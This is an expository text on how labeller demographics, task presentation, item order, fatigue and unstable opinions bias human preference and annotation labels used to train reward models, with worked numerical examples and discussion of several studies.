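Many studies have found that labels differ between groups of labellers. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which age and education affected whether labellers saw Wikipedia comments as attacks, and conservative labellers were less likely to flag anti-Black language. Labellers in the US were more likely than those in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image. In two studies, including the one on Wikipedia comments, models trained on labels from different groups, such as men and women, made different predictions.

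PRISM offers evidence closer to preference data. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by people's ratings, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among Africans. But rankings based on any 100 people were noisy, and only 118 participants came from Africa, so chance may account for part of these shifts. In another analysis, they let small groups choose a model for everyone. When a group came from a single demographic, its choice tended to leave people outside that demographic worse off. Oddly, 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the US population as a whole than 100 people from the representative sample, but non-white people did worse under the white group's choice.

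Other studies have found that demographics predict rather little. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. In one, gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, were poor predictors of disagreement about hate speech. Another found no significant gender differences across several tasks. In a third, race mattered for hate speech but gender and education did not, while people's social media use and their opinions about toxic content were very informative. A developer who records only age and gender may therefore miss the traits that drive the labels.

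Zhang and colleagues' YouGov survey supports the same conclusion. The values people preferred in chatbot responses varied a great deal within each of the five countries but little between them. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared a model adapted to each participant's past ratings with one trained on everyone's ratings. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but adapting to the individual added only a little. This small gain is weaker evidence that people agree than it may seem, because people with different tastes also ask different things. A model trained on pooled ratings can pick up some of those tastes from the prompt.

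Even if a study finds that demographics don't help predict individual labels, the choice of labellers can still bias the results. In the worked example, someone who knows nothing about a labeller should always guess A, and will be right 60% of the time. Knowing which half of the population the labeller comes from doesn't improve this, because the best guesses are right 50% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, which averages to 60%. The pool is still biased by 5 points.

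A clear difference between groups can also mislead. Each set of responses in the YouGov survey included an unedited one from Llama, Meta's language model, which Americans chose 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices from the analysis in which they found the countries alike. Some of the 26-point gap may reflect translation rather than a difference in taste, because the Americans read the responses in the original English and half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi.

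## How the presentation of a comparison changes the answer

Even a perfectly representative pool of labellers would give different answers in different layouts. The way a comparison is presented can interfere with any of the four steps of answering (comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping) or lead people to skip some of them.

### From the question to the click

Suppose a user asks whether to repair or replace a fifteen-year-old boiler. Response A recommends a repair, while response B sets out the costs of both options without recommending either. A labeller has to choose the more helpful response. They first decide whether "helpful" means giving advice or giving information (comprehension). They then recall what they know about boilers, perhaps including a recent bill (retrieval), and weigh A's clear advice against B's figures (integration). Finally, they have to express a slight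 preference for A using the buttons on the screen (mapping). If the only buttons are A and B, a slight preference and a strong one produce the same label.

People don't always take the steps in this order. Eckman and colleagues note that reading the answer options can change how someone interprets the question, or bring more information to mind. For example, a labeller who sees a "both are wrong" button might go back and check the costs in response B.

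Each step in answering a comparison takes effort, and someone with hundreds to label has good reason to satisfice, or settle for a good-enough answer. Survey respondents are especially likely to skip instructions when they think they already understand the concept, and most people think they understand "helpful". Some respondents choose the same button position every time, or learn to give answers that avoid follow-up questions. If a labelling tool required a written reason for every "much better", labellers might learn to click "slightly better" instead.

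Satisficing can produce a left-right position effect. Suppose 60% of people who compare the responses carefully prefer A, but a fifth of all labels come from people who always choose the response on the left. A then gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of the labels when it is on the left and 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% when it is on the right. A developer who always put A on the right would therefore train the reward model to favour B. Showing each order half the time gives A 58%. Randomising the order stops the careless labels from favouring either response, but they still pull the result towards 50%, which reduces the implied reward gap from 0.41 to 0.32. The theory doesn't predict which side gains. A labeller who reads both responses but remembers the second one better would tend to choose the one on the right.

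Earlier comparisons can also affect later ones. After a bad response, a mediocre one may look good (a contrast effect), or the bad impression may carry over to it (an assimilation effect). These effects are a greater risk to ratings than to direct choices. If a bad example makes a labeller equally more generous to both A and B, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the predicted choice. But if the labeller rates A just after the bad example and B ten minutes later, only A benefits. A developer who derives a preference from the two ratings would then record a preference for A that came from the order in which the responses were shown.

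Ratings and choices also differ in how labellers turn a judgment into an answer. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 7, a labeller may give both responses a 6, even though they would pick one if they had to choose. Seeing the responses together can also draw attention to small differences that would hardly matter to someone who read only one of them.

The wording of a question mostly affects comprehension. Survey researchers have found that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Examples in the instructions can have a similar effect. Respondents who see only common examples of a category tend to leave out less common ones, so guidelines that illustrate "harmful" only with weapons might lead labellers to overlook bad medical advice.

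Many tools collect several judgements about the same item, either as a list of boxes to tick on one screen or as a separate yes-or-no question for each judgement. In surveys, people given a list often tick the first one or two options that fit and stop, whereas separate questions make them consider every option. But yes-or-no questions are prone to acquiescence, a tendency to say yes whatever the question.

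Fatigue makes all the shortcuts more likely. If the share of labellers who automatically pick the left response rises from 20% to 40% by the end of a session, the gap between A's win rates on the left and on the right grows from 20 points to 40. Labellers may also not notice their mistakes. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), they failed to detect that researchers had swapped their recorded preferences.

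### Five versions of one labelling task

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-documented test of how task design affects labelling. The researchers randomly assigned people to different screens, then trained models on the resulting labels. They recruited 917 people in the US through Prolific and asked them whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They chose 3,000 English-language tweets from an existing collection, deliberately including many on which earlier labellers had disagreed. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five versions of the task. Three people labelled each tweet in each version, which produced almost 45,000 pairs of judgements.

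| Version | What labellers saw | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All the tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All the tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

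Because the assignment was random and the tweets were the same, the differences in the table come from presentation or chance. Kern and colleagues found no meaningful demographic imbalance among the five groups. Moving from one screen to two raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by about 7 percentage points. Hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% in version A to 33.5% in version D.

The smaller differences are less certain. Hate speech labels were 1.4 percentage points less common in version C than in version B. Kern and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but its standard error would be about 0.7 points if the labels were independent, so the true difference could be very small.

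The single screen may have produced the fewest labels of both kinds because labellers ticked the first box that fitted and stopped, or because seeing the categories side by side made them focus on the distinction between hateful and merely offensive. The data can't separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a sixth version that reversed the order of the boxes. Acquiescence may also have increased the number of labels on the separate screens, which turned the list into yes-or-no questions.

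Results from versions D and E hint at fatigue. Labellers marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when they did the offensive language task first, but 54.4% when they did it after a full round of hate speech labelling. Hate speech labels also fell, from 33.5% to 31.8%, when the hate speech task came second. Kern and colleagues suggest boredom or tiredness as a cause but had not tested for either.

The size and direction of such effects can change between experiments. Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Beck and colleagues (2022) in which the single screen produced more offensive-language labels (40.0%) than either of two split-screen versions (35.4% and 33.8%), but in the 2023 experiment it produced fewer. A developer therefore can't correct for a single-screen layout by adding a fixed number of percentage points.

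To see whether the differences in labels affected models trained on them, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, separately on each version's labels for 2,250 tweets. They tested every model on labels from all five versions for the other 750 tweets and averaged the results over ten training runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that people had put in the category and its accuracy on the rest. For offensive language, the model trained on version A scored 77.2%, and the others between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% for version C to 70.4% for version B.

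The models' predictions differed more clearly. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On offensive language, the models trained on versions B to E agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90), but less with the model trained on version A (0.68 to 0.75). The underlying majority labels agreed less, particularly on hate speech (0.48 to 0.60). But those majorities came from different groups of three people, and the groups would have disagreed on some tweets even with identical screens.

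These results don't show which version is best. Eckman and colleagues present the comparison of A and B as a case where a survey finding improved the training data, because the model trained on version B did better on several measures. Kern and colleagues are more cautious and say that no version was clearly superior. Their caution seems right, because there is no agreed truth about which tweets are offensive, and a higher rate of labels isn't necessarily more accurate. If each model had learned a distinct standard from its version, one would also expect it to do best on test labels from that version, but this did not happen.

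### The order of the items

Beck and colleagues (2024) followed up this work by looking at when labellers saw each tweet. Eckman and colleagues report that labellers were less likely to flag a tweet as hate speech or offensive language if it appeared later in the sequence. The study's design could not show why labellers flagged fewer of the later tweets.

Labellers might have grown tired, become used to offensive material, or compared each tweet with the worst ones they had already read. These explanations lead to different predictions. If fatigue is responsible, labels should depend on how many tweets the labeller has already seen. If a contrast effect is responsible, labellers should be less likely to flag a tweet that comes right after a very hateful one, wherever the two appear in the session.

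*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a contrast effect that one labeller noticed in their own scoring. After several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next text a lower subjectivity score than they otherwise might have. This is only one person's impression, but each labeller saw the texts in a different random order, so context effects could have made labellers with the same standards appear to disagree. An analyst could easily mistake this for a difference in taste.

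Kern, Beck and their colleagues studied hate speech and offensive language, not preferences between responses, so their results may not carry over. A labeller who becomes less strict during a session will flag fewer tweets, but when comparing two chatbot responses, the same labeller may become more lenient towards both and still pick the same one. Fatigue could affect the choice more if it makes people click without reading.

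### Evidence from preference labels

There is less randomised evidence for preference labels. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared human choices with those of three language models acting as judges, with the responses in random order. Humans preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. All three models favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

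The meaning of the even split in human choices depends on when the shuffling happened. If people saw the responses in random order, the split means that position had no effect on average. If researchers shuffled the pairs only afterwards, before passing them to the models, the split would be about even regardless of any position bias people had. The models' tendency to favor one position is easier to interpret because they judged the shuffled pairs. Among evenly matched responses, a 60% share for the second position is equivalent to a bonus of 0.41 on the reward scale. When one response is clearly better, the same bonus changes fewer choices, so an overall share of 60% would require a larger bonus.

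The choice between rating and ranking has a more visible effect. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings and rankings separately, from people and from an AI system. It converted the ratings into rankings, so that a 5 for response A and a 4 for response B counted as a preference for A. These converted rankings were often inconsistent with the rankings collected directly, for both human and AI labellers.

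This inconsistency also affected which system seemed better. The researchers used ratings and rankings separately to guide best-of-n, in which a language model writes several responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. When people ranked the responses, the rankings-based system's win rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than the original language model's, and the ratings-based system's was 5.3 points higher. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings-based system did slightly better, with a lead of 5 points over the original model compared with 4 for the rankings-based system.

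The format may not cause all of the inconsistency. People sometimes change their minds, and two labellers can disagree whatever the scale. A researcher would also need to collect the same kind of feedback twice to find out how much the format adds.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the question they asked labellers. The labellers compared short sequences of moves by a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching a goal. A labeller can judge a sequence by its total points or by how far its moves fell short of the best available. These criteria can favour different sequences, for instance when a vehicle collects more points despite making worse decisions.

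Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards a chosen criterion: showing them the relevant calculations, training them to apply it, or changing only the question. The first two brought people's choices close to the criterion. Changing the question also moved choices towards it, but the effect was statistically significant only for some criteria in some settings. When people had to learn a criterion and then apply it to a new task, their choices no longer followed one of the criteria, which the researchers think may be due to fatigue.

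These labellers were not comparing chatbot responses, where the two criteria usually coincide because the model makes only a single decision. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can change preference labels without trying to change what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this as useful, since a reward model learns better from people who judge in the way its design assumes. But the developer must first decide which criterion is right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their labels when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A sentence about the purpose of the task can therefore influence the labels.

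An extra step before labelling may also affect the answers. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who went through a step designed to draw out their lived experience with 44 who did not. The first group gave higher average harm ratings (3.12 against 2.78), and their labels for the same item varied more. The difference appeared both among people with relevant lived experience (3.16 against 2.88) and among those without it (3.08 against 2.68), so a difference in the proportion of people with that experience doesn't explain it. It is a clean presentation effect only if people were assigned to the extra step at random. In addition, participants rated harm rather than choosing between responses.

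Answers about opinions seem more sensitive to all these influences than answers about facts. Eckman and colleagues explain that people often form an opinion only when someone asks for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues make the same argument about preference labels.

### The labeller's state

A labeller can also answer the same comparison, presented the same way, differently because their own state has changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stressful working conditions may gradually shift what labellers prefer. It suggests that people under sustained strain may favour responses that immediately acknowledge emotions and offer unconditional validation before practical advice.

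The strain on annotators could come from the preference work itself, if many prompts concern abuse or self-harm. It could also carry over from other work, such as moderating violent content for the same contractor. Strain from the preference work is partly an order effect, because earlier comparisons influence later ones. Strain from other work is not part of the presentation, and a better interface would not remove it.

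The paper illustrates the possible effect with a simple formula. Let p_0 be the probability that an unstrained labeller prefers response A, f the fraction of labels that strained labellers supply, and δ the change that strain makes to the probability. The average probability is then

p = p_0 + fδ

If f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the average rises by 0.03. If the labels were otherwise evenly split, 53% would favour A, and the implied reward gap would be 0.12 instead of zero.

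Shared conditions would also make the labels less informative. If each group has n labellers and the answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 labellers would provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. These are illustrative numbers from the paper. According to the paper, nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF labellers.

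The evidence of strain on workers comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where reports describe disturbing material, high workloads and little support. It is not known whether similar conditions are common in preference labelling, or whether they change the labels.

The version of the paper dated 30 September 2026 describes a planned pilot study but reports no measurements. Researchers would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, to versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model, from three stages of its training. They would then measure features of the responses, such as how soon they validate the user's feelings. No human labellers would take part. The paper acknowledges that even a positive result would show only that the measurements detect a certain emotional style, not what causes that style. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied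 the preference ratings for new comparisons in Tulu's training, so the link to the state of human labellers would be especially indirect.

A direct test would need either a controlled experiment or data on labellers. The paper suggests comparing people's ratings in neutral and stressful conditions, which would require ethical review because it could cause further trauma.

### Keeping the labeller fixed

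Researchers can give a language model the same item to label in two presentations, with no memory of the first when it labels the second, which is almost impossible with people. They can then observe both potential answers, Y_b and Y_d, apart from some random variation between runs. Since the labeller is the same, the difference between them can't be due to selection.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to position by asking a model to compare each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of comparisons in one study and 8.5% in another. When the researchers repeated 493 identical requests, the winner changed in only 1.4%. In the first study, the model favoured the second option by about 3.6 points. In the second, the flips almost cancelled, leaving an average lean of 0.3 points. An even split between first and second positions therefore doesn't rule out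 an effect of position on individual answers.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, extended the approach to the 3,000 tweets from the 2023 experiment. They had seven language models label every tweet under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. The designs varied in three ways:

- The model judged offensive language and hate speech separately, or together with one or the other first.
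- It received tweets one at a time or in batches of six.
- It gave only labels, or labels with a confidence score.

Repeated runs of the same model and design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. When the design changed but the model didn't, the median kappa fell to 0.76. Batching the tweets lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points.

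Choosing a model is the machine equivalent of choosing a labeller, so this experiment can compare the effect of that choice with the effect of presentation. Changing the design produced a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points in the share of tweets labelled offensive, compared with 3.3 points for changing the model. For hate speech, the figures were 5.7 and 6.9. Presentation mattered about as much as the choice of labeller, at least for the models and designs tested.

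The effects also depended on which model was labelling. Batching raised the share of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. A correction that works for one labeller could therefore make another's labels worse, and the same could be true of groups of people with different reading habits.

Language models cannot replace people in this kind of test. Reiter and colleagues found that putting both categories in one task lowered the share of tweets that humans labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Among designs without confidence scores, the share of hate speech labels varied 1.9 times as much for the models as for humans, although the two sets of designs were not identical. A developer who tested a new labelling screen only on language models could therefore misjudge both the size and the direction of its effect on people.

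## What counts as a labeller's true preference

When a labeller's answer changes with the presentation, a developer can call either answer an error only by comparing it with a true value. But nothing outside the labeller determines which of two polite emails that person prefers. A developer can define the true value in at least three ways, and each leads to a different interpretation of the same labels.

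### Three notions of truth

Suppose 100 people compare two responses, A and B. If they see the responses side by side, 60 choose A, but if they see them stacked, 50 do.

One view is that each comparison has a single right answer, the μ_j of the earlier formula. If A is better, 40 people are wrong in the side-by-side layout and 50 in the stacked one, so stacking increases error. If B is better, 60 are wrong side by side and 50 stacked, so stacking reduces it. On this view, all disagreement is error. That works when one response recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, but less well when the responses differ only in tone.

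On another view, each labeller has their own right answer, μ_ij, so the 60–40 split may contain no errors. But anyone who picks A in one layout and B in the other has gone against their own preference once, unless they had none. Between 10 and 90 of the 100 people switch, depending on how many switches cancel out. The totals don't show which layout reflects people's true preferences.

A developer can also avoid assuming a hidden true preference by choosing a benchmark presentation and treating each person's answer there as the standard. If the side-by-side layout is the benchmark, 60% is correct by definition and the presentation effect is −10 points. The formulas for S and M use this definition, so they require no theory of what goes on in a labeller's mind.

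The benchmark notion is weak because the labels can never reveal a bad benchmark. Hox, De Leeuw and Zijlmans (2015) point out in *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys* that when two survey modes produce different average scores, one mode may be biased, or both may be, in different ways. A developer therefore has to defend the benchmark on other grounds, for instance that it resembles the way users will read responses in the finished product.

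### Splitting a label into its parts

The model that Chew and colleagues propose covers both a shared truth and personal ones. In the shared version, they split the error in a label into three parts:

ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

- β_j is the difficulty of item j. Everyone may struggle with an ambiguous claim about whether coffee cures depression.
- ρ_i is the stable tendency of labeller i. Someone without medical knowledge may get a claim about vitamin D wrong every time.
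- σ_ijt is momentary noise. A tired labeller may misjudge which planet is closer to the Sun on one occasion and get it right on the next.

Labels are categories, so these parts add up on a hidden scale, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. Adding on the hidden scale multiplies the odds. Suppose a labeller gets ordinary items right 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. A hard item that divides the odds by 3 lowers this to 75%. If carelessness divides them by 3 again, the labeller is right only 50% of the time. The same carelessness lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points on the hard item but would lower it by only 15 on an ordinary one.

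The full model adds the personal departure δ_ij:

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

The first term is the label the labeller believes is right, and the other three affect how reliably they express that belief. Two people with different standards may disagree about whether an insult is offensive, which is a difference in δ_ij. But if both consider sarcasm offensive and one of them keeps missing it, they differ in ρ_i.

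The model has no term for presentation, so any presentation effect ends up in one of the other terms. If each labeller always uses the same device, the layout's effect goes into ρ_i. If the layout changes between sessions, its effect goes into σ_ijt. If everyone sees the same layout, its effect on an item becomes part of β_j, and comparing labellers cannot reveal it.

### The test with four labellers

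The 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analysed come from the dataset *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four labellers marked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged blind which of the pooled labels and reasons made sense.

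Chew and colleagues used this second round to define an error in two ways. If the truth is shared, a label is an error when it differs from the label most approved in the review. If the truth is personal, a label is an error when the labeller later rejected their own label and reason. A third analysis covered every judgement in the review, including judgements of other people's labels. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance on the log-odds scale.

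| Source of variation | Shared truth | Personal truth | All review judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Person who gave the label | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Person who reviewed it | – | – | 1.16 |
| Pairing of labeller and reviewer | – | – | 0.23 |
| "Trial" | 0.05 | – | – |

When there is a shared truth, items differ far more than labellers do. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. But Chew and colleagues counted an item as ambiguous if reviewers accepted more than one label for it, so the finding partly restates the disagreement it is meant to explain.

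The "trial" figure of 0.05 is poor evidence of momentary noise because the two trials were two ways of scoring a single label, not repeat labels of the same item. One of the two scores also took into account whether the reason given for the label made sense.

When each labeller's own judgement counts as the truth, nearly all the measured variation is between labellers. The estimates imply that a typical labeller rejected about 7% of their own labels, while a labeller one standard deviation above that rejected about 21%. The odds of error were now about a third lower for ambiguous items. People tended to stand by their own reading of a sentence even when others read it differently.

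Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truth describes this task better, but the evidence is mixed. A person may reject many of their own labels because they labelled carelessly or because they review strictly. In the last column, which separates labelling from reviewing, the reviewer mattered a great deal (1.16) and the labeller hardly at all (0.02), so strict reviewing seems the more likely explanation.

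The paper's criterion for personal truth was that the labeller and pairing variances should be much larger than the item variance, but in the last column both are smaller. Chew and colleagues emphasize the pairing figure of 0.23, which suggests that some people consistently accept each other's reasoning. But four of the sixteen pairings have someone reviewing their own labels, and people may simply find their own reasons convincing. Two people may also agree because they use the same shortcut, as the paper acknowledges. With only four people, any estimate of how much labellers vary is rough.

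### Taste or error

Suppose one labeller chooses the longer response much more often than everyone else. They may value detail, which is a taste, or they may skim and take length as a sign of thoroughness, which they would regard as a mistake if they noticed it. In the model, δ_ij represents the taste and ρ_i the mistake. But if both are stable, each adds a constant amount to every comparison between a long and a short response. The labels depend only on the sum of the two, so a length bonus of 0.8 could be all taste, all error or half of each.

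More labels from the same person would measure the 0.8 more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much of it is error and how much is taste. To find out, a developer could, for example, ask the labeller to reread some of the pairs slowly and decide which response they stand by. If the preference for length disappears, the original choices were probably errors. If it remains, it is more likely to be taste.

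Self-review relies on the second answer being closer to the truth than the first, which can fail badly if labellers see what they supposedly chose. *Aligning to Illusions* swapped four recorded choices for each of 50 people. Thirty-nine of them noticed none of the swaps. Some people justified the response they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Hiding the earlier answer avoids this problem.

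The wording of the review matters too. Reviewers in *VariErr NLI* judged whether a reason made sense, and someone could accept reasons for two different labels. A labeller might likewise see sensible reasons for preferring A and for preferring B, so labellers reviewing preference data would have to say which one they prefer.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

Even a careful second reading may not help if the labeller never had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is common. People often answer questions on which they have no view, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.

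Even people who care about a topic may construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The order or wording of the question can then change their answer, and someone who chooses A over B may even rate B higher. Answers can also be artifacts of the task, as when a labeller misunderstands the scale. These cases look the same in a single label, so Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check labels before combining them.

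The argument depends on how common such answers are in preference data. Converse's respondents had to give opinions on political issues, whereas a labeller compares two finished responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing responses is often easier, and worry mainly about judgements on things like political neutrality, harm or emotional support.

To test for unstable answers, they looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had rated the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and by 35 on average. They then sorted the cases into four categories.

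| Category | Example of one person's ratings | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude, or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question in a better way, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A response that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task, or screen labellers |
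| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

What counts as a labeller's true preference depends on the category. A genuine preference is a personal truth, μ_ij, even if the labeller expresses it unreliably. A non-attitude has no μ_ij. A constructed preference may be sincere, but it depends on how the comparison is presented, so it can only be judged against the answer under a chosen benchmark.

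The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues chose because the ratings were inconsistent. They say the analysis can't show how common each category is among other labels. They also interpreted the cases themselves. They classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude, and present this link between content and category as support for their scheme. But they had used the type of content to help assign the categories, so a strong link was almost inevitable.

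Some of the swings in ratings may be contrast effects. Participants in PRISM saw several models' responses together when they gave their opening ratings, so the same greeting might score 100 next to three clumsy ones and 50 next to three better ones.

The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. The paper's main analysis finds a difference of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%). A robustness check with the same similarity threshold finds one in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the others, people may have given different scores because the text differed.

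### The wording test

Ghafouri and colleagues used another dataset, PluriHarms, to examine wording. Its labellers rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave them 673 pairs of ratings from 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, they judged one prompt to be more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail.

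For the equivalent pairs, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns. For the other four pairs, 8% of people rated the supposedly milder prompt over 15 points more harmful.

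The results for individual pairs are more informative:

| Equivalent pair | Ratings over 30 points apart | Average rating for each wording |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

The average shifts by about 15 points between the reactor prompts, as one would expect if most people found one wording more alarming. The app prompts have almost as many large individual differences, but these nearly cancel out in the average. Either the wording pushes different people in opposite directions, or many of them would give a different number each time they saw the same prompt.

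PluriHarms can't show how much of the 22.2% is due to the wording, because nobody rated an identical prompt twice. It therefore lacks a baseline like the repeated requests in *JEV versus LLMs*.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some readers might disagree. For example, one of the app prompts says that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Someone who rates the two prompts differently may be responding to the substance of the request.

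### From unstable ratings to unstable choices

Both tests used ratings, whereas most reward models learn from choices between two responses. If both ratings move by the same amount, the choice stays the same.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested directly whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared two responses to one of their own earlier ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, rising to 74% when they had originally called one response "much better" and falling to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers didn't select these comparisons for inconsistency, so the test is a better guide to ordinary labels than the 44 cases from PRISM. But 75 comparisons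 are too few for a precise estimate, and a change to "about the same" counted as not repeating the choice.

An agreement rate of 68% between a labeller's repeated answers is consistent with very different kinds of preference. Suppose, ignoring ties, that every labeller leans towards one response and picks it 80% of the time. The chance of making the same choice twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If labellers instead have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%, the chance is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68 again. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. With a fourth answer, the predictions differ slightly, as all four would match 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

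### The random-utility reply

A defender of ordinary reward models could say that none of this matters much. In a random-utility model such as Bradley-Terry, how much a person likes each option varies from one occasion to the next, and the probability of choosing an option measures the strength of the preference. On this view, someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a reward gap of ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10, which the developer can train on.

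Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. They object that the model gives the same treatment to variation from people who have no preference and to variation that depends on the wording or order of the responses, which a reward model shouldn't learn. A developer could add separate parameters for each labeller and item, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these kinds of variation call for different remedies, and that the inconsistency they found is not symmetrical noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent labellers tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so removing them changes some of the majority verdicts.

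The objection about non-attitudes is weaker when nobody cares about the comparison. If everyone chooses between two greetings at random, the reward model learns a gap of zero, which fairly summarises their indifference. The objection is stronger when only some people have a view. If 36% of labellers always choose A because they prefer it and the rest choose at random, A gets 68% of the labels and the reward model learns a gap of 0.75, even though everyone with an opinion prefers A. Whether that gap is too small depends on whether the developer wants to count the indifferent labellers.

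Variation due to presentation is a more serious problem for the reply. If a labeller always picks A when it is on the left and half the time when it is on the right, A wins 75% of the time only if both orders are equally common. If the developer always puts A on the left, A wins every time. So "75% of contexts" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the mix of contexts, which in effect serves as a benchmark presentation.

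### Different readings of "helpful"

A labeller can also consistently answer a question that the developer didn't mean to ask. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. Response A lists practical steps and response B offers sympathy. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A labeller who takes it to mean supportive will choose B today and again next month, so a repeat test would rate them as perfectly reliable.

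Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. To test it, researchers ask several questions about the same quality and fit a model to the answers. For a single question, the model is

answer = intercept + loading × quality + error

where quality is what the labeller really thinks of the response, the loading is how strongly the answer reacts to it, and the intercept is the starting level. Researchers then test for three increasingly strict kinds of equivalence, which Hox and colleagues describe:

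- Configural equivalence: the same questions belong together in every group.
- Metric equivalence: the loadings are also equal.
- Scalar equivalence: the intercepts are equal as well, so that people with the same opinion give the same answer on average.

Suppose two groups agree that response A has a quality of 4 and response B a quality of 2. The first group has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, so it rates them 4 and 2. If the second group has an intercept of 1 and the same loading, it rates them 5 and 3. The gap is still 2, so the predicted choices stay the same. If the second group instead has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 0.5, it rates them 2 and 1, and the gap is halved. Unequal loadings are therefore the bigger problem for preference data, although a developer who compares average ratings between groups also needs equal intercepts.

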